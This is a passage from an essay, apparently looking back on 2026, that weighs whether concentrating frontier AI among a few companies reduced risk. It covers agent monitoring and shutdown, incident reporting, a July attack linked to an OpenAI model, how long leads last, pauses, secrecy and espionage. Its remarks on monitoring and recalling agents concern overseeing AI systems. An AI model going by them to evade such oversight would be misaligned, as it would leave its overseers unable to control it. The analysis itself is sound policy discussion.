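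Concentration does help monitoring in one respect. A company that runs 30,000 agents on its own platform can keep records of all of them and shut them all down. Nobody could do either if 30,000 people each ran one agent at home.

### The missing comparison

We can't tell from 2026 how much danger the small number of holders prevented, because we can't compare it with a 2026 in which a thousand organisations held models as capable as Astra and Mythos. The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that concentration worked. Suppose someone began the year thinking that the yearly risk with few holders was equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A year without a catastrophe had a 99% chance of happening in the first case and 95% in the second, so that person should now put the chance of the lower figure at 51%, up from 50%.

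Smaller incidents could be more informative because they are more common, but the number recorded depends on how hard people look. OpenAI found many of its incidents because it reviewed its agents' activity after July, and a company that never looked would have recorded fewer. For the same reason, if many holders had frontier AI, there might be more incidents but fewer reports of them.

Still, we can reason about particular cases. If OpenAI had published the weights of the model behind the July attack, the danger would surely have been greater, because other people could have run the model without monitoring and nobody could have recalled it. But if another company had discovered the message board in June, it might have warned OpenAI before the attack. This is a reason to give outsiders access to a company's records, which doesn't require giving them the model.

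### How long the lead might last

The companies can restrict a skill only until another developer's model has it. By the estimate mentioned earlier, developers with less money have often matched the leaders after a year or two. The gap in one dangerous skill, such as hacking, may be longer or shorter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does not expect his company's position to last. In August he spoke of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

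A temporary lead can still be valuable if defenders use the time. Around the beginning of December, three US government cybersecurity bodies issued a statement about recent advances in breaking encryption. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. thezvi warns in *AI #197* that AI will keep gaining unanticipated abilities, and that some could have terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. A one-year lead over attackers would give an organisation that needs six months to replace its encryption enough time to do so, but a three-month lead would leave it exposed.

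Pauses use up some of this time. If open-weight models are six months behind and keep advancing at the same pace, a six-week delay by the leaders uses up nearly a quarter of their lead, or about an eighth if the models are a year behind. The loss would be smaller if the followers relied on distillation, as some developers do. They train their models on the output of better ones, so they would have nothing new to copy while the leaders held back.

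Keeping a model secret also shortens the time defenders have to prepare. If a company finishes a model in January, tells nobody until July, and an open-weight model matches it the following January, defenders have had six months to prepare instead of twelve. Giving selected organisations early access reduces this loss, provided they include the people who maintain the software everyone else relies on. A hospital with old computers would benefit only once its suppliers had fixed their products.

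Theft could end the lead much sooner. In the autumn the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives allegedly discussed confidential research. The charge is unproven, and Clayton did not say that any state was behind it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He said companies and the government have to guard against both commercial and state espionage. Amodei wants stronger protection for weights and research secrets, measures against distillation, and a block on shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China. These measures could make the lead last longer and so give careful companies more time to slow down, but they would also leave a few American companies in control of the most capable AI for longer.
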